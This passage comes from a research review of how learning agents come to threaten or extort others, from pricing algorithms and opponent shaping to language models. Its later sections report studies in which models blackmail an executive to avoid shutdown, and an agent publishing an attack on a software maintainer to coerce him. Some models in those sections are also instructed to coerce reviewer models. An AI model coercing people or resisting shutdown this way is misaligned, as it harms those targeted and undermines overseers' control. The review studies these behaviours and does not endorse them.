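Population-based training sometimes led to cooperation even when T was 1. So did plain Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, where the agent mostly cooperated in 10 of 30 runs. Krueger and colleagues explain that the agent usually repeats its last action, so most of the rounds in which it cooperates follow rounds in which it also cooperated, and this correlation makes cooperating look better than it is. The Q-learning agent cooperated like this only when they gave it a particular starting state and an artificial first memory.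 A is less likely to make this mistake, because its utility depends only on whether B has paid, which A sees before it acts.

As a remedy, the researchers moved the learners between copies of the environment after every step, so that each learner's cooperation benefited the next one to arrive. This "context swapping" brought cooperation close to its normal level in most cases, though cooperation still reached 20% in some runs with ten learners. The equivalent for A would be to face a new target in every round, so that other threateners would collect the payments its punishments produced.

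Context swapping didn't help in a simulated news service, where readers became more interested in whatever the system showed them and left if they disliked it. Population-based training made the system's predictions more accurate, but it also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. However, the simulated readers and the agent's past self respond according to fixed formulas, whereas B would also be learning.

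### Programs that punish price cuts

In some research on pricing, two learners adapt to each other. A firm's price affects its own profit directly, so pricing is only a partial analogue of the payment example. But a firm can also influence its rival's future prices by punishing price cuts, much as A influences B by punishing refusals.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, simulated two competing firms whose prices were set by Q-learning programs. Each program could choose from 15 prices, from just below the competitive level to just above the monopoly level, and remembered both firms' last prices. It treated its rival's price like any other feature of its situation. The programs chose prices at random at first, and did so less often as time went on. A session ended when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000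 periods, which took about 850,000 periods on average for mid-range settings.

Profits settled 70% to 90% of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. To find out why neither program undercut the other, Calvano and colleagues forced one of them to do so for one period. The other cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. In more than 95% of cases, the program forced to cut its price earned less than it would have without the cut.

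High prices were much less common when the programs gave less weight to future profits, as the calculation for A would suggest. Lowering their discount factor from the usual 0.95 to 0.35 reduced the profit gain from about 85% to 16%, not much more than the 12% that could result from rounding competitive prices up to the nearest available price. Programs that couldn't remember past prices, and therefore couldn't punish price cuts, also gained little. Collusion was also harder when one firm entered and left the market at random. Punishments were then mild, and price cuts were often profitable.

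The programs needed hundreds of thousands of periods to learn all this, which might be too slow for a real market. But *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that deep reinforcement learning, which uses neural networks, reached collusive strategies sooner than Q-learning in some runs.

### Did the programs really learn to punish?

High prices could also result if the programs never learn that undercutting would be profitable. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) calls collusion "genuine" if it depends on rewards and punishments, and "spurious" if it depends on a failure to learn. Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin argued in 2023 that imperfect exploration explains the seemingly collusive results. John Asker, Chaim Fershtman and Ariel Pakes (2024) found that prices fell to the competitive level when short-sighted programs also calculated what they would have earned at prices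 they didn't charge.

Calvano and colleagues argued against a purely mechanical explanation. After a small forced price cut, both programs cut their prices further before raising them again. This would be odd if prices were just drifting back to their earlier level, but it makes sense as a punishment.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, tested the explanation more directly. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the same kind of market, turned learning off, and examined what each program would do in every situation. Like Calvano and colleagues, they found that a one-period price cut usually lost money; it did so in 92% of their pairs. But they also calculated the best response to each program's fixed strategy, and found that switching to it would have raised the other program's profits by 17.5% on average. Both programs were already doing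 as well as they could against each other in only one pair.

The programs responded to a forced price increase in much the same way as to a cut. In 960 of the 1,024 pairs, the other program lowered its price and both then returned to their usual prices. This doesn't rule out punishment, because a punishing strategy may respond to any departure from the agreed price. Another test was more damaging. It matched the programs with an opponent that cooperates until someone undercuts it and then charges the competitive price forever. Within four periods, 77% of the programs had undercut this opponent.

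Lopes de Moraes and De Losso also matched programs from different pairs. On a scale where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price, the average price fell from 0.67 to 0.13. The programs' tables could hold a proper punishment strategy, since the researchers wrote two by hand in the same format, but training hadn't produced one. The researchers attribute this to exploration fading as prices settle, so the programs gain little experience of anything else and never find the more profitable deviations.

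These experiments used a fixed training period, unlike the original ones. When the researchers retrained five pairs with the original stopping rule, the average gain from the best response was still 10.4%, although five pairs is a small sample. In both studies, then, the learned responses deter a simple price cut. The studies differ on whether this amounts to a punishment scheme, and the answer depends on which deviations such a scheme has to deter.

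A may deter a single refusal but learn to stop punishing B if B keeps refusing. B may also comply when there is no threat. If A harms B at random early in training, B may come to associate refusal with harm, stop refusing, and never find out that A has stopped harming it. To show that A has learned a threat, an experimenter would have to make B refuse repeatedly after training and measure both how A reacts and whether B could do better by refusing.

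Some learners provably acquire a rule that includes punishment. *Learning to Charge More* describes a proof that a Q-learner playing against itself can learn "win-stay, lose-shift", which means keeping an action after a good result and changing it after a bad one. A player that follows this rule stops cooperating after the other player exploits it. But the proof assumes that both players share one table of estimates, so whatever one learns also changes the other's rule. The proof also depends on optimistic starting estimates.

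### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows that a seller can raise prices without punishing anyone. One seller uses a no-regret algorithm, which over a long period earns almost as much as the best single price would have. The other seller then chooses a fixed probability distribution over prices and draws from it in every round, ignoring what its rival does. If this distribution earns the second seller at least as much as choosing prices at random, both sellers get a substantial share of the monopoly revenue.

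For example, suppose a learner and a second seller compete for one customer, who will pay up to 1 and buys from the cheaper seller. The second seller chooses its price at random, with probability 0.37/x that it exceeds x, for x between 0.37 and 1. The learner then expects to earn x × 0.37/x = 0.37 from any price x in that range. A slight adjustment to the distribution makes a price just below 1 the learner's best choice. The second seller then undercuts it about 63% of the time and also earns about 0.37 on average. The customer pays about 0.74 on average, although competition would normally bring the price close to 0. This agrees with the numerical results of Arunachaleswaran and colleagues, which suggest that prices can reach at least 2/e (about 0.74) of the monopoly level.

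The second seller's rule changes the learner's rule, which changes the learner's price and therefore the second seller's profit. Like the band's influence on its fan, this influence works through the decision rule and involves no threat. The second seller can find such a rule without modelling the learner, by trying different distributions for long enough to see how much each one earns. But A couldn't get paid this way in the payment example, where its rule has to depend on whether B pays.

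The result also depends on the sellers learning in different ways. Many standard no-regret algorithms are "mean-based", meaning they mostly choose whatever would have done best against the average of their opponent's past behaviour, as if the opponent will go on behaving as it has so far. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that when both sellers in the simple market above use mean-based algorithms, prices converge to the competitive level.

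## Would a learner that anticipates others' learning discover it?

An ordinary learner in A's position gets a gradient of zero in the payment example because it holds B's rule fixed. A learner that uses opponent shaping instead looks for the rule that will give it the highest utility after B has learned from that rule.

### The extra term

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced the best-known version, LOLA. Let θ¹ and θ² stand for the two agents' rules, and V¹ and V² for their expected utilities. A LOLA agent supposes that its opponent is about to take one ordinary gradient step of size η:

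Δθ² = η ∇_θ² V²

It then tries to increase V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its utility after that step. For small steps this is roughly V¹ + (Δθ²)ᵀ ∇_θ² V¹, and differentiating with respect to θ¹ gives the direction in which the agent moves:

∇_θ¹ V¹ + η (∇_θ² V¹)ᵀ ∇_θ¹∇_θ² V²

The first term is the ordinary gradient. The second multiplies what the agent would gain from a change in the opponent's rule by the effect of its own rule on the direction in which the opponent learns. (Foerster and colleagues treat the gain as a constant when they differentiate.)

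In the payment example, B pays with probability r, and A harms B with probability p after a refusal and q after a payment. B's expected utility is r(−2 − 5q) + (1 − r)(−5p). If B's learning rate is α, its next step is

Δr = α[5(p − q) − 2]

and A's utility after that step is

3(r + Δr) = 3r + 3α[5(p − q) − 2].

The derivative is +15α with respect to p and −15α with respect to q. A therefore immediately starts learning to harm B more after refusals and less after payments.

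Suppose that p, q and r all start at 0.5, that α is 0.1, and that A's own learning rate is also 0.1.

| Updates | p | q | r if A anticipates B's learning | r if A doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.60 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

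B first learns to refuse, because the threat isn't yet strong enough, and then learns to pay. If A doesn't anticipate B's learning, A stays at p = q = 0.5, and B stops paying after three updates.

If harming B lowers A's utility by 1, the ordinary gradient is no longer zero and pushes A away from punishing refusals. When B pays half the time and A never harms it, the ordinary gradient for p is −0.5 and the extra term is still 15α, so A starts to punish refusals only if α is above about 0.03. If harming B doesn't affect A's utility, any α above zero is enough.

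The result also depends on how B's rule is represented. Neural networks usually learn a number φ and convert it into a probability, for example by r = 1/(1 + e^(−φ)). The extra term for p then becomes 15α[r(1 − r)]². This is 0.94α when r is 0.5, but only about 0.0015α when r is 0.01. If A met B after B had settled on refusing, this term would barely move A towards the threat.

### What A has to know

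To calculate the extra term exactly, A needs to know B's utility function, B's current rule, and how B learns. Foerster and colleagues compared two versions of LOLA that need less of this information. One estimates the derivatives from sampled play, though it still uses the opponent's rewards, and the other also infers the opponent's rule from its behaviour. In the game they used, a red and a blue agent collect coins, and when one takes a coin of the other's colour, it gains 1 point and the other agent loses 2. About 80% of the coins that LOLA agents picked up were their own colour when they could read each other's rules, but only about 60% when they had to infer them. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour.

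In the payment example, A doesn't need to know what paying costs B, because that cost drops out of the derivative. But this also means A can learn to threaten B when no threat would work. If paying cost B 6, for example, no threat could make B pay, but the extra term for p would still be +15α. A would learn to punish every refusal, because each increase in p slightly slows B's move towards refusing. A coercer that calculated B's best response would find the threat useless, but LOLA accounts for only one step of B's learning.

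LOLA also assumes that B is an ordinary learner. Suppose instead that B uses LOLA too. B then expects A to take an ordinary gradient step, which is zero whatever B does, so B's extra term is also zero. B therefore learns exactly as in the table and ends up paying, so anticipating learning in this way gives it no extra protection. If harming B lowers A's utility by 1, the extra term does push B towards refusing while B pays less than half the time, but against a full threat this push is too weak unless B expects A to learn at a rate above 0.6.

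### Extortion in the repeated prisoner's dilemma

Nearly all experiments on opponent shaping use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a form of extortion was already known from theory. William Press and Freeman Dyson described it in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma Contains Strategies that Dominate Any Evolutionary Opponent* (2012) and showed that a player who remembers only the previous round can fix a linear relationship between the two players' long-run scores, whatever the other player does.

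For example, let each player get 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect, and let a lone defector get 2 and a lone cooperator −1. An extorter who wants three times the other player's score can use this rule:

| Previous round | Probability that the extorter cooperates |
|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 0.8 |
| Only the extorter cooperated | 0.3 |
| Only the other player cooperated | 0.5 |
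| Both defected | 0 |

The other player's score then depends on how often it cooperates:

| Other player cooperates | Extorter's average | Other player's average |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 |
| Half the time | 0.64 | 0.21 |
| Always | 1.29 | 0.43 |

The other player does best by always cooperating, even though the extorter takes most of the gain, so a learner that follows its own gradient will tend to give in. As in the payment example, the other player learns from experience that defecting leads to worse treatment, without any announcement from the extorter.

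The other player can retaliate by cooperating less. If it drops from always cooperating to cooperating half the time, it loses about 0.21 and the extorter loses about 0.64. Two extorters playing each other both get 0, because each can have three times the other's score only if both scores are 0.

People do retaliate like this. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion Subdues Human Players but Is Finally Punished in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, matched people with computer programs that played either extortionate or generous strategies. The extortionate programs earned more than each of their human opponents. But they earned less than the generous programs did, because people refused to cooperate fully with extorters even though this lowered their own earnings. A learner that expects B to follow B's own gradient would overestimate how much it could extort from people like these.

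### Shaping learners that don't anticipate

Foerster and colleagues gave each agent a rule of five probabilities, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. Two ordinary learners ended up defecting. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, both did better than two ordinary learners did, and the LOLA agent did only somewhat better than its opponent, so its influence was only mildly exploitative.

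Looking further ahead makes the exploitation much stronger. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, treated a whole repeated game as a single move in a larger game. After each repeated game the opponent updates its rule, and the shaping agent chooses a new rule for the next one. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise its total over 100 of the opponent's updates, so it doesn't need to differentiate through the opponent's learning or know the opponent's rewards. (In the prisoner's dilemma it could still see the opponent's current rule.)

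*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models. Two copies of Gemma 2, a small open model with about 2 billion parameters, played five consecutive games of 20 rounds each. One copy, the ordinary learner, was updated after every game. The other, the shaper, was updated only after all five and was given a running count of past outcomes.

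The table scales the prisoner's dilemma results so that 0 is each player's payoff if both always defect and 1 is the payoff if both always cooperate.

| Learner | Opponent | Learner's score | Opponent's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Ordinary learner | 0.72 | 0.46 |
| Model-free shaper | Ordinary learner | 1.49 | −0.14 |
| Model-free shaper | LOLA | 1.27 | −0.09 |
| Language-model shaper | Ordinary language-model learner | 1.48 | −0.45 |

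The opponents' negative scores show that the agent did more than extort them. A victim of extortion in Press and Dyson's sense does best by giving in, but these opponents would have done better by always defecting. Lu and colleagues found that their agent first rewarded cooperation and then, once the opponent was cooperating, switched between extorting it and defecting. The opponent learned in small steps and never caught up. The language-model shaper likewise cooperated less and less as training went on, and by the end it defected against an opponent that nearly always cooperated. Threats play little part in that final state, since the opponent gains nothing by complying.

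Lu and colleagues removed this advantage by training their agent against an opponent that saw the agent's next rule and played a best response to it. The agent still scored 1.29 on the common scale, and the possible payoffs against its rule lay close to a straight line that favoured it, as Press and Dyson's theory predicts. This result is better evidence of extortion than the higher scores against slow learners.

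The result against LOLA depends on how the agent was trained. Lu and colleagues used two training methods and reported the better result for each opponent. The score of 1.27 came from a genetic algorithm, which copies and randomly alters the best performers. The agent trained with policy gradients only drew with LOLA, with each scoring about 0.97.

Extortion can also appear without a special learning rule. In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) gave an agent a memory that covered many games, so that it could watch its opponent's rule change. They derived the policy gradient for the agent's total reward over those games. The opponent learned from a batch of games played in parallel, so any single action had little effect on its next update, but that update affected every later game in the batch. Their gradient includes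 all of these effects, whereas simpler gradients underweight them. Agents trained with it extorted ordinary learners even if they started out always defecting.

They also tried a game where players earn rewards by picking apples, which grow faster if somebody cleans a river. Either player can briefly freeze the other. The agents got ordinary learners to do more than their share of the cleaning and to freeze the agents less often. But those learners also earned more than they did alongside agents trained with other methods, so it isn't clear that the influence harmed them.

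Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, used a method even closer to ordinary learning. They first trained an agent against randomly chosen fixed strategies in games of 100 rounds. The agent learned to work out which strategy it was facing and adapt within the game, without any change to its network's weights. They then froze this agent and trained a new one against it, and the new agent learned to extort the frozen one. With a standard actor-critic method, the new agent averaged about 1.25 per round, more than the 1 it would get from mutual cooperation. With a method that plans ahead using a learned model of the game, it averaged about 0.9, still more than its opponent got.

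The actor-critic learner treats the other agent as part of its environment, so it doesn't anticipate learning in LOLA's sense. It found extortion because its opponent adapted within a single game, so the reward it was maximising already included the later effects of its actions. The payment example has the same structure when B learns quickly and A values later rounds.

### When both sides shape

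Two LOLA agents usually learned to cooperate. In 81% of 50 runs, their rules were consistent with tit-for-tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move. In a separate comparison, they scored 0.96 each on the common scale. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that anticipated its opponent's use of LOLA. It scored 0.83 against a LOLA agent's 0.86, so the extra anticipation left both worse off than two LOLA agents playing each other. Lu and colleagues' agents also mostly played tit-for-tat and reached 0.99 each when trained with one another, but only after a schedule in which they first faced ordinary learners and then gradually met each other more often.

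Meulemans and colleagues explain why such a schedule helps. Against an ordinary learner, an agent gains by moving from defection to extortion. When two extorters then train against each other, each one's rule rewards the other for cooperating more, so both become cooperative. Groups that mixed ordinary learners with learning-aware agents therefore came to cooperate, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection because no agent could watch another learn and discover that its own behaviour made a difference.

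Weis and colleagues found the same pattern. Their extorters cooperated after training together in pairs, although some pairs trained with the actor-critic method later went back to defecting. Agents that trained half the time against each other and half the time against random fixed strategies also learned to cooperate. They defected if the researchers told them whom they were playing or left out the fixed strategies, because they then had no need to adapt within a game, and so their opponents couldn't shape them.

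Mutual shaping can also go badly. In Chicken, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves gains 1, and both lose 100 if neither swerves. Lu and colleagues found that LOLA agents tended to go straight after their first update to make the other swerve. This worked against most learners, but two LOLA agents playing each other averaged −85.96 each. *COLA* (2022), by Timon Willi and colleagues, describes LOLA agents as "arrogant" because they expect to shape their opponents without having to adapt themselves.

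Looking further ahead can make this worse. Meulemans and colleagues varied how many of the opponent's future steps LOLA took into account. Two agents cooperated when they looked a few steps ahead, but scored poorly when they looked many steps ahead. To find out why, the researchers trained a new ordinary learner against an agent using one of the resulting rules. That agent extorted the learner, which showed that the original two had each been trying to extort the other, much like the two sides in a commitment race, rather than giving up and defecting.

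The order of commitment also mattered. In Chicken, the model-free shaper got −0.94 and LOLA got 0.87 when the shaper started each run from a random rule. When the shaper could also learn which rule to start with, it got 0.5 and LOLA got −1.5.

Agents trained to shape may also be hard to exploit. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, first showed that ordinary reinforcement learning made several language models greedy in three bargaining and cooperation games. They then trained Qwen 2.5, a model with 7 billion parameters, using a method called Advantage Alignment. An advantage is the amount by which an action turns out better than average. At time t, the method replaces the agent's own advantage A¹ₜ with

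A¹ₜ + βγ A²ₜ Σ_{k<t} γ^(t−k) A¹ₖ

where A²ₜ is the other agent's advantage, γ is the discount factor and β sets the weight of the extra term. If the agent has recently done well, the extra term favours actions that help the other agent. If it has done badly, the term favours actions that hurt the other agent.

In the payment example, A would learn the threat under this rule. Suppose p, q and r are all 0.5, and B's and A's decisions count as successive time steps. After a refusal, A is 1.5 below its average, and harming B puts B 2.5 below its average. Leaving out β and discounting, the product of these two differences is +3.75, so A learns to harm B after refusals. After a payment, the product is −3.75, so A learns to leave B alone.

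Piche and colleagues found that their agents mostly cooperated with each other and punished greedy opponents. In a game about dividing items whose values both players know, the agents averaged 109.8 with each other, compared with 82.5 for two greedy players. They exploited an agent that always cooperated, scoring 134 to its 102.7. When the researchers froze these agents and trained a new learner against them with ordinary reinforcement learning, the learner ended up cooperating. A new learner trained the same way against GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger model set to low reasoning effort, exploited it, partly by misstating the rules of the game. Advantage Alignment needs the other agent's advantages during training. Two of the eight training runs still produced greedy agents.

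This doesn't imply that mutual shaping would protect B in the payment example. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player can hurt the other and both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so two extorters can settle on cooperating. In the payment example, only A can do harm. B can withhold payment, but its extra term in LOLA is zero, so LOLA gives it no reason to withhold payment to influence A.

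### Exploiting learners with a guarantee

B might use a no-regret algorithm, which in the long run does almost as well as B's best single action would have. *Strategizing against No-Regret Learners* (Deng, Schneider and Sivan, 2019) proves that, under mild conditions, an opponent that plans ahead can get at least as much against such a learner as a Stackelberg leader would get. In the payment example, a no-regret B learns to pay if A keeps up the threat, and A's payoff averages nearly 3.

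Mean-based learners are even more exploitable. Deng and colleagues showed that in some games an opponent can get more from such a learner than a Stackelberg leader could. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2018) showed that a seller can extract nearly the full value of the goods from a mean-based buyer.

A can't get more than 3 per round in the payment example, but against a mean-based B it can stop threatening early. Suppose A threatens B for 1,000 rounds while B tracks what each of its options would have earned. Paying is then ahead by 3,000. If A now stops punishing refusals, refusing gains on paying by 2 per round, so B keeps paying for another 1,500 rounds. A would have punished a refusal in 40% of the 2,500 rounds, which is the threshold at which B is indifferent. Deng and colleagues also proved that a learner with a stronger guarantee, called no swap regret,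 limits its opponent to what a Stackelberg leader would get. That doesn't help B here, because a Stackelberg leader gets 3 per round.

### Has anyone tested a game like the payment example?

In all the experiments above, an agent's action also affects its own payoff. With the payoffs used here, defecting in the prisoner's dilemma raises the defector's payoff by 1 whatever the other player does. Going straight in Chicken brings either a small gain or a crash. The learners therefore had an ordinary gradient from their own actions as well as a reason to shape the other player's learning, and their behaviour reflects both. As of late 2026, no one seems to have published an experiment that trains a shaping learner whose utility is not a descendant of its decision.

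This difference could make the threat easier or harder to learn than extortion in the prisoner's dilemma. It could be easier because no immediate loss opposes the shaping term, so even a weak one is enough to change A's behaviour. It could be harder because A gets nothing from harming B until B changes its behaviour, whereas an extorter in the prisoner's dilemma profits from defecting while it punishes, and can therefore keep punishing a stubborn opponent for a long time. If B has almost stopped paying, the signal that would teach A to make the threat has almost disappeared too.

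## Do language-model agents make threats, and do threats work on them?

The learners in the last two sections could learn to make threats only by adjusting their rules in response to rewards. A language model learns from text, some of it about blackmail and extortion, so it could make a threat even if it has never been rewarded for one.

What we can infer from a threat therefore depends on where it came from. A threat is *instructed* if somebody told the model to coerce another agent. It is *prompted* if nobody did, but the scenario gave the model a motive and something to threaten with. It is *learned* if the model makes it because threats brought reward in training. Only learned threats bear directly on the question that Kenton and colleagues left open.

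### The blackmail scenarios

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which a model works through a fictional company's email. In the best-known test, the model learns from the emails that an executive is about to shut it down and that he is having an affair. Nobody asks the model to do anything about either. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%.

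We can draw this scenario like the payment example. B is the executive, who cancels the shutdown or goes ahead. A is the model, which sees his decision and then reveals the affair or keeps quiet:

B → A, A → U_B, B → U_B, B → U_A

Cancelling the shutdown corresponds to paying. Revealing the affair hurts the executive but doesn't stop the shutdown, so the model gains only if he cancels because he expects it to reveal the affair otherwise.

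Published samples of the models' reasoning partly fit this graph. In a typical sample from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), the model treats the affair as leverage for preventing the shutdown. But in another sample, a model with further training also considers telling the company's leadership about the affair, which might damage the executive's credibility and cause delays. If that could work, the graph needs an arrow A → U_A. The model would then have a reason to reveal the affair after a refusal but not after a cancellation, so its threat would be credible without any commitment.

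The usual scoring separates these two uses of the secret. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) ran a modified version of the tests in *It's Just a Small Weapon* and published the instructions for their automated judge. Under those instructions, a response counts as blackmail only if the agent contacts the victim and implies that his secret will come out unless he complies, so telling his boss in order to get him fired doesn't count.

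The judge scores a message, though, and sending a message is an ordinary decision. The executive reads the message before he chooses, so sending it affects U_A along a causal path, as signing a contract did when we redrew the payment example. The score also doesn't measure what the model would do after a refusal, so a bluff counts the same as a threat the model would carry out.

It is also unclear what U_A should represent. In some versions the model has a stated goal, such as serving American interests, and the shutdown matters because it would end the model's work towards that goal. But *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) points out that models resorted to blackmail even when their replacement would have the same goals. An agent that cared only about the goal would gain nothing from a cancelled shutdown, so the arrow B → U_A would disappear and the threat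 would be pointless. The paper suggests that the model responds to a threat to itself, not to its goals. Alternatively, the model may not have chosen the threat for its effects.

### Where the blackmail came from

Kutasov and colleagues' explanation is closer to the second possibility. They concluded that the blackmail came mostly from a gap in Claude 4's safety training, rather than from training that accidentally encouraged it. The safety training consisted almost entirely of chat, without the tools that an agent uses. They think the model treated the prompt in the blackmail scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it based on patterns in its original training text.

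Some of their evidence comes from training a model on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave) and fictional stories about well-behaved AI systems. The blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In a related test about sabotaging research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude.

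Examples of good behaviour helped more when they included reasons for it. About 10,000 transcripts in which a model resisted similar temptations reduced average misbehaviour across three tests from 22% to only 15%. Transcripts that also discussed the model's values reduced it to about 3%.

Kutasov and colleagues also found that further reinforcement learning made the models behave better, which they take as evidence that reward wasn't the cause. But this training used only tasks aimed at harmlessness, so the result doesn't rule out an effect from the rest of Claude 4's training.

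A more direct test would remove the executive's power to cancel the shutdown. If a model threatens him because he might cancel it, the threats should then stop. The version in which the replacement shares the model's goal comes close to this test, at least for a model that pursues only its stated goal, because such a model gains nothing by avoiding the shutdown. Some models still used blackmail in that version.

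### How newer models score

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 on scenarios much like the test, so their low scores are weak evidence of how they behave elsewhere. It didn't train later models on such scenarios, but Kutasov and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 also scores 0%. The Next Web (2026) reported in May that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 had scored zero.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) describes a small replication with GPT-5.4 nano, Grok 4.1 Fast, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. None committed blackmail in 24 runs, although at least half the outputs broke off before the model had clearly refused. The paper suggests that developers' training now covers the scenario because it has been public for so long. This can't explain Kutasov and colleagues' experimental results, because the models they used finished their original training before Anthropic published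 the scenario.

*AM-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of familiarity by using 35 new scenarios in which a model discovers both a threat to its interests and an opportunity to misbehave. Of the ten models tested, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro misbehaved most often, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 almost never did. Misbehaviour includes deception and sabotage as well as coercion, so the results don't measure blackmail alone.

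At least one incident has also occurred outside the laboratory. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes an autonomous agent that submitted code to matplotlib, a software library for drawing graphs. When a human maintainer rejected the code, the agent published an attack on him to coerce him into reversing the decision. Because the agent had already done this harm, the attack gave the maintainer a reason to comply only if he thought that complying would prevent further attacks or get this one withdrawn.

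### Threats made on instruction

*Inter-Agent Influence* (Smith, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested whether one language model can coerce another. In three of its settings, an attacking model submits flawed work that a reviewing model must approve or reject. The work is a product feature that breaches data-protection rules, a program with a security hole, or a research report that departs from its registered plan. Six models played the attacker and three played the reviewer.

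The attacker was instructed to use coercive threats but was not told what leverage it had. It had to work that out from its tools, some of which let it file reports against the reviewer or a named person involved in the project. The reviewer got an alert after each report, so an attacker could make its threats credible by filing one report and then threatening to file another.

These settings resemble the payment example. A report against the reviewer doesn't make the reviewer approve anything, but the prospect of one might. (The code-review setting is less clear-cut, because one of its tools let the attacker seek approval by another route.)

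Attackers differed greatly in how often they made threats. Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to coerce in 95% of runs. Claude Opus 4.6 refused in only 26%, but it rarely made a threat in the other runs. The table gives results for four of the attackers across the three settings.

| Attacker | Runs with a threat | Runs that ended in approval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Nearly all | 13% |
| Grok 4.20 | Nearly all | 12% |
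| Kimi K2.6 | 98% | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Almost none | 18% |

Reviewers seldom gave in to coercion. They approved about 8% of submissions when the attacker simply presented its work, and about 14% when it had instructions to coerce. Instructions to persuade raised approval by 19 percentage points, and instructions to deceive raised it by 31.

Threats may explain little of even the 6-point rise. Opus 4.6 won approval as often as Kimi K2.6 while making almost no threats. Attackers instructed to coerce could also keep trying after a rejection, whereas the ordinary runs ended at the reviewer's first decision. At the reviewer's first reply, approval rates differed by only 0.7 points. The largest rise, 14 points, came in code review, where the reviewer's policy required it to ignore business pressure and organisational consequences. Approvals did not detectably rise in the data-protection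 setting, where the reviewer had more discretion.

The reviewers' explanations also support this conclusion. Smith and colleagues found 71 sentences in approval messages that mentioned the threats or the harm they involved, and none gave either as a reason for approving. Nearly all of the 943 approvals that followed a threat came either in the reviewer's first reply or after the attacker had also argued its case. The arguments may have convinced the reviewers, or, as Smith and colleagues suggest, they may have given the reviewers a way to back down without appearing to. We can't tell which explanation is right from a model's stated reasons.

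When reviewers rejected the work after a threat, they identified the coercion in 80% of cases and said in 77% that it had no bearing on their assessment. They did so even when a named person might suffer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 added in 13% of its rejections that approving under coercion would itself be a failure.

Smith and colleagues say that coercion backfired when Gemini 3.1 Pro tried it on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in the data-protection setting, where approvals fell by 9 points. But the threats may not have caused the drop, because approvals for the same pair also fell by 9 points when Gemini was instructed to persuade and by 10 when it was instructed to deceive.

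These refusals don't show that the reviewers had adopted a policy of resisting threats. A model instructed only to write accurate reviews may give no weight to being reported, in which case even a credible threat to report it could not work. The models in the surrogate-goal experiments, by contrast, were protecting someone's business, and they sometimes gave in.

Threats seemed more effective in a fourth setting, where two assistants negotiated a meeting time for their employers. Attackers instructed to coerce got their preferred time in 53.5% of runs, compared with 2.7% when both sides negotiated normally. Another 44.7% of runs ended without a meeting, mostly when the target was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which tended to offer a compromise.

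But the attacker also had instructions not to give up its preferred time, which may explain much of the gain. The two Claude attackers made threats in only a handful of runs, yet their average results against the other two targets improved by 0.33 to 0.43 on a scale from 0 (no meeting or a costly time) to 1 (the preferred time). If an assistant can't back down, its counterpart must either accept the assistant's preferred time or have no meeting. As in Chicken, commitment creates this pressure even without a threat of additional harm.

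### Looking for threats learned from reward

Khursheed and colleagues studied models that received rewards for misbehaving, though not for making threats. They first trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution with rules such as being honest and avoiding harm. They tested the original model and the newly trained ones on scenarios where they could blackmail someone, leak secrets or let somebody die. None of the models blackmailed anyone.

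The researchers then used reinforcement learning to reward some copies for answering disguised harmful requests and others for cheating on programming tasks. Harmful actions in the test scenarios became more common in the first group and slightly more common in the second. The rate was 6 to 11 points lower in a control experiment without harmful requests than in the first group, which suggests that rewarding misbehaviour caused the rise. But the rate combines all three kinds of harm, and the example the researchers print is a leak, so these results don't show whether blackmail increased. Any increase in blackmail would have been a side effect, because the training rewarded other behaviour.

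Imitation can also change how often models make threats. *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* (2026) reports on versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, trained on synthetic transcripts of agents using tools. Blackmail rates were below 3% for all of them, but highest in models trained on transcripts of adversarial behaviour. Filtering the harmful actions out of those transcripts made little difference.

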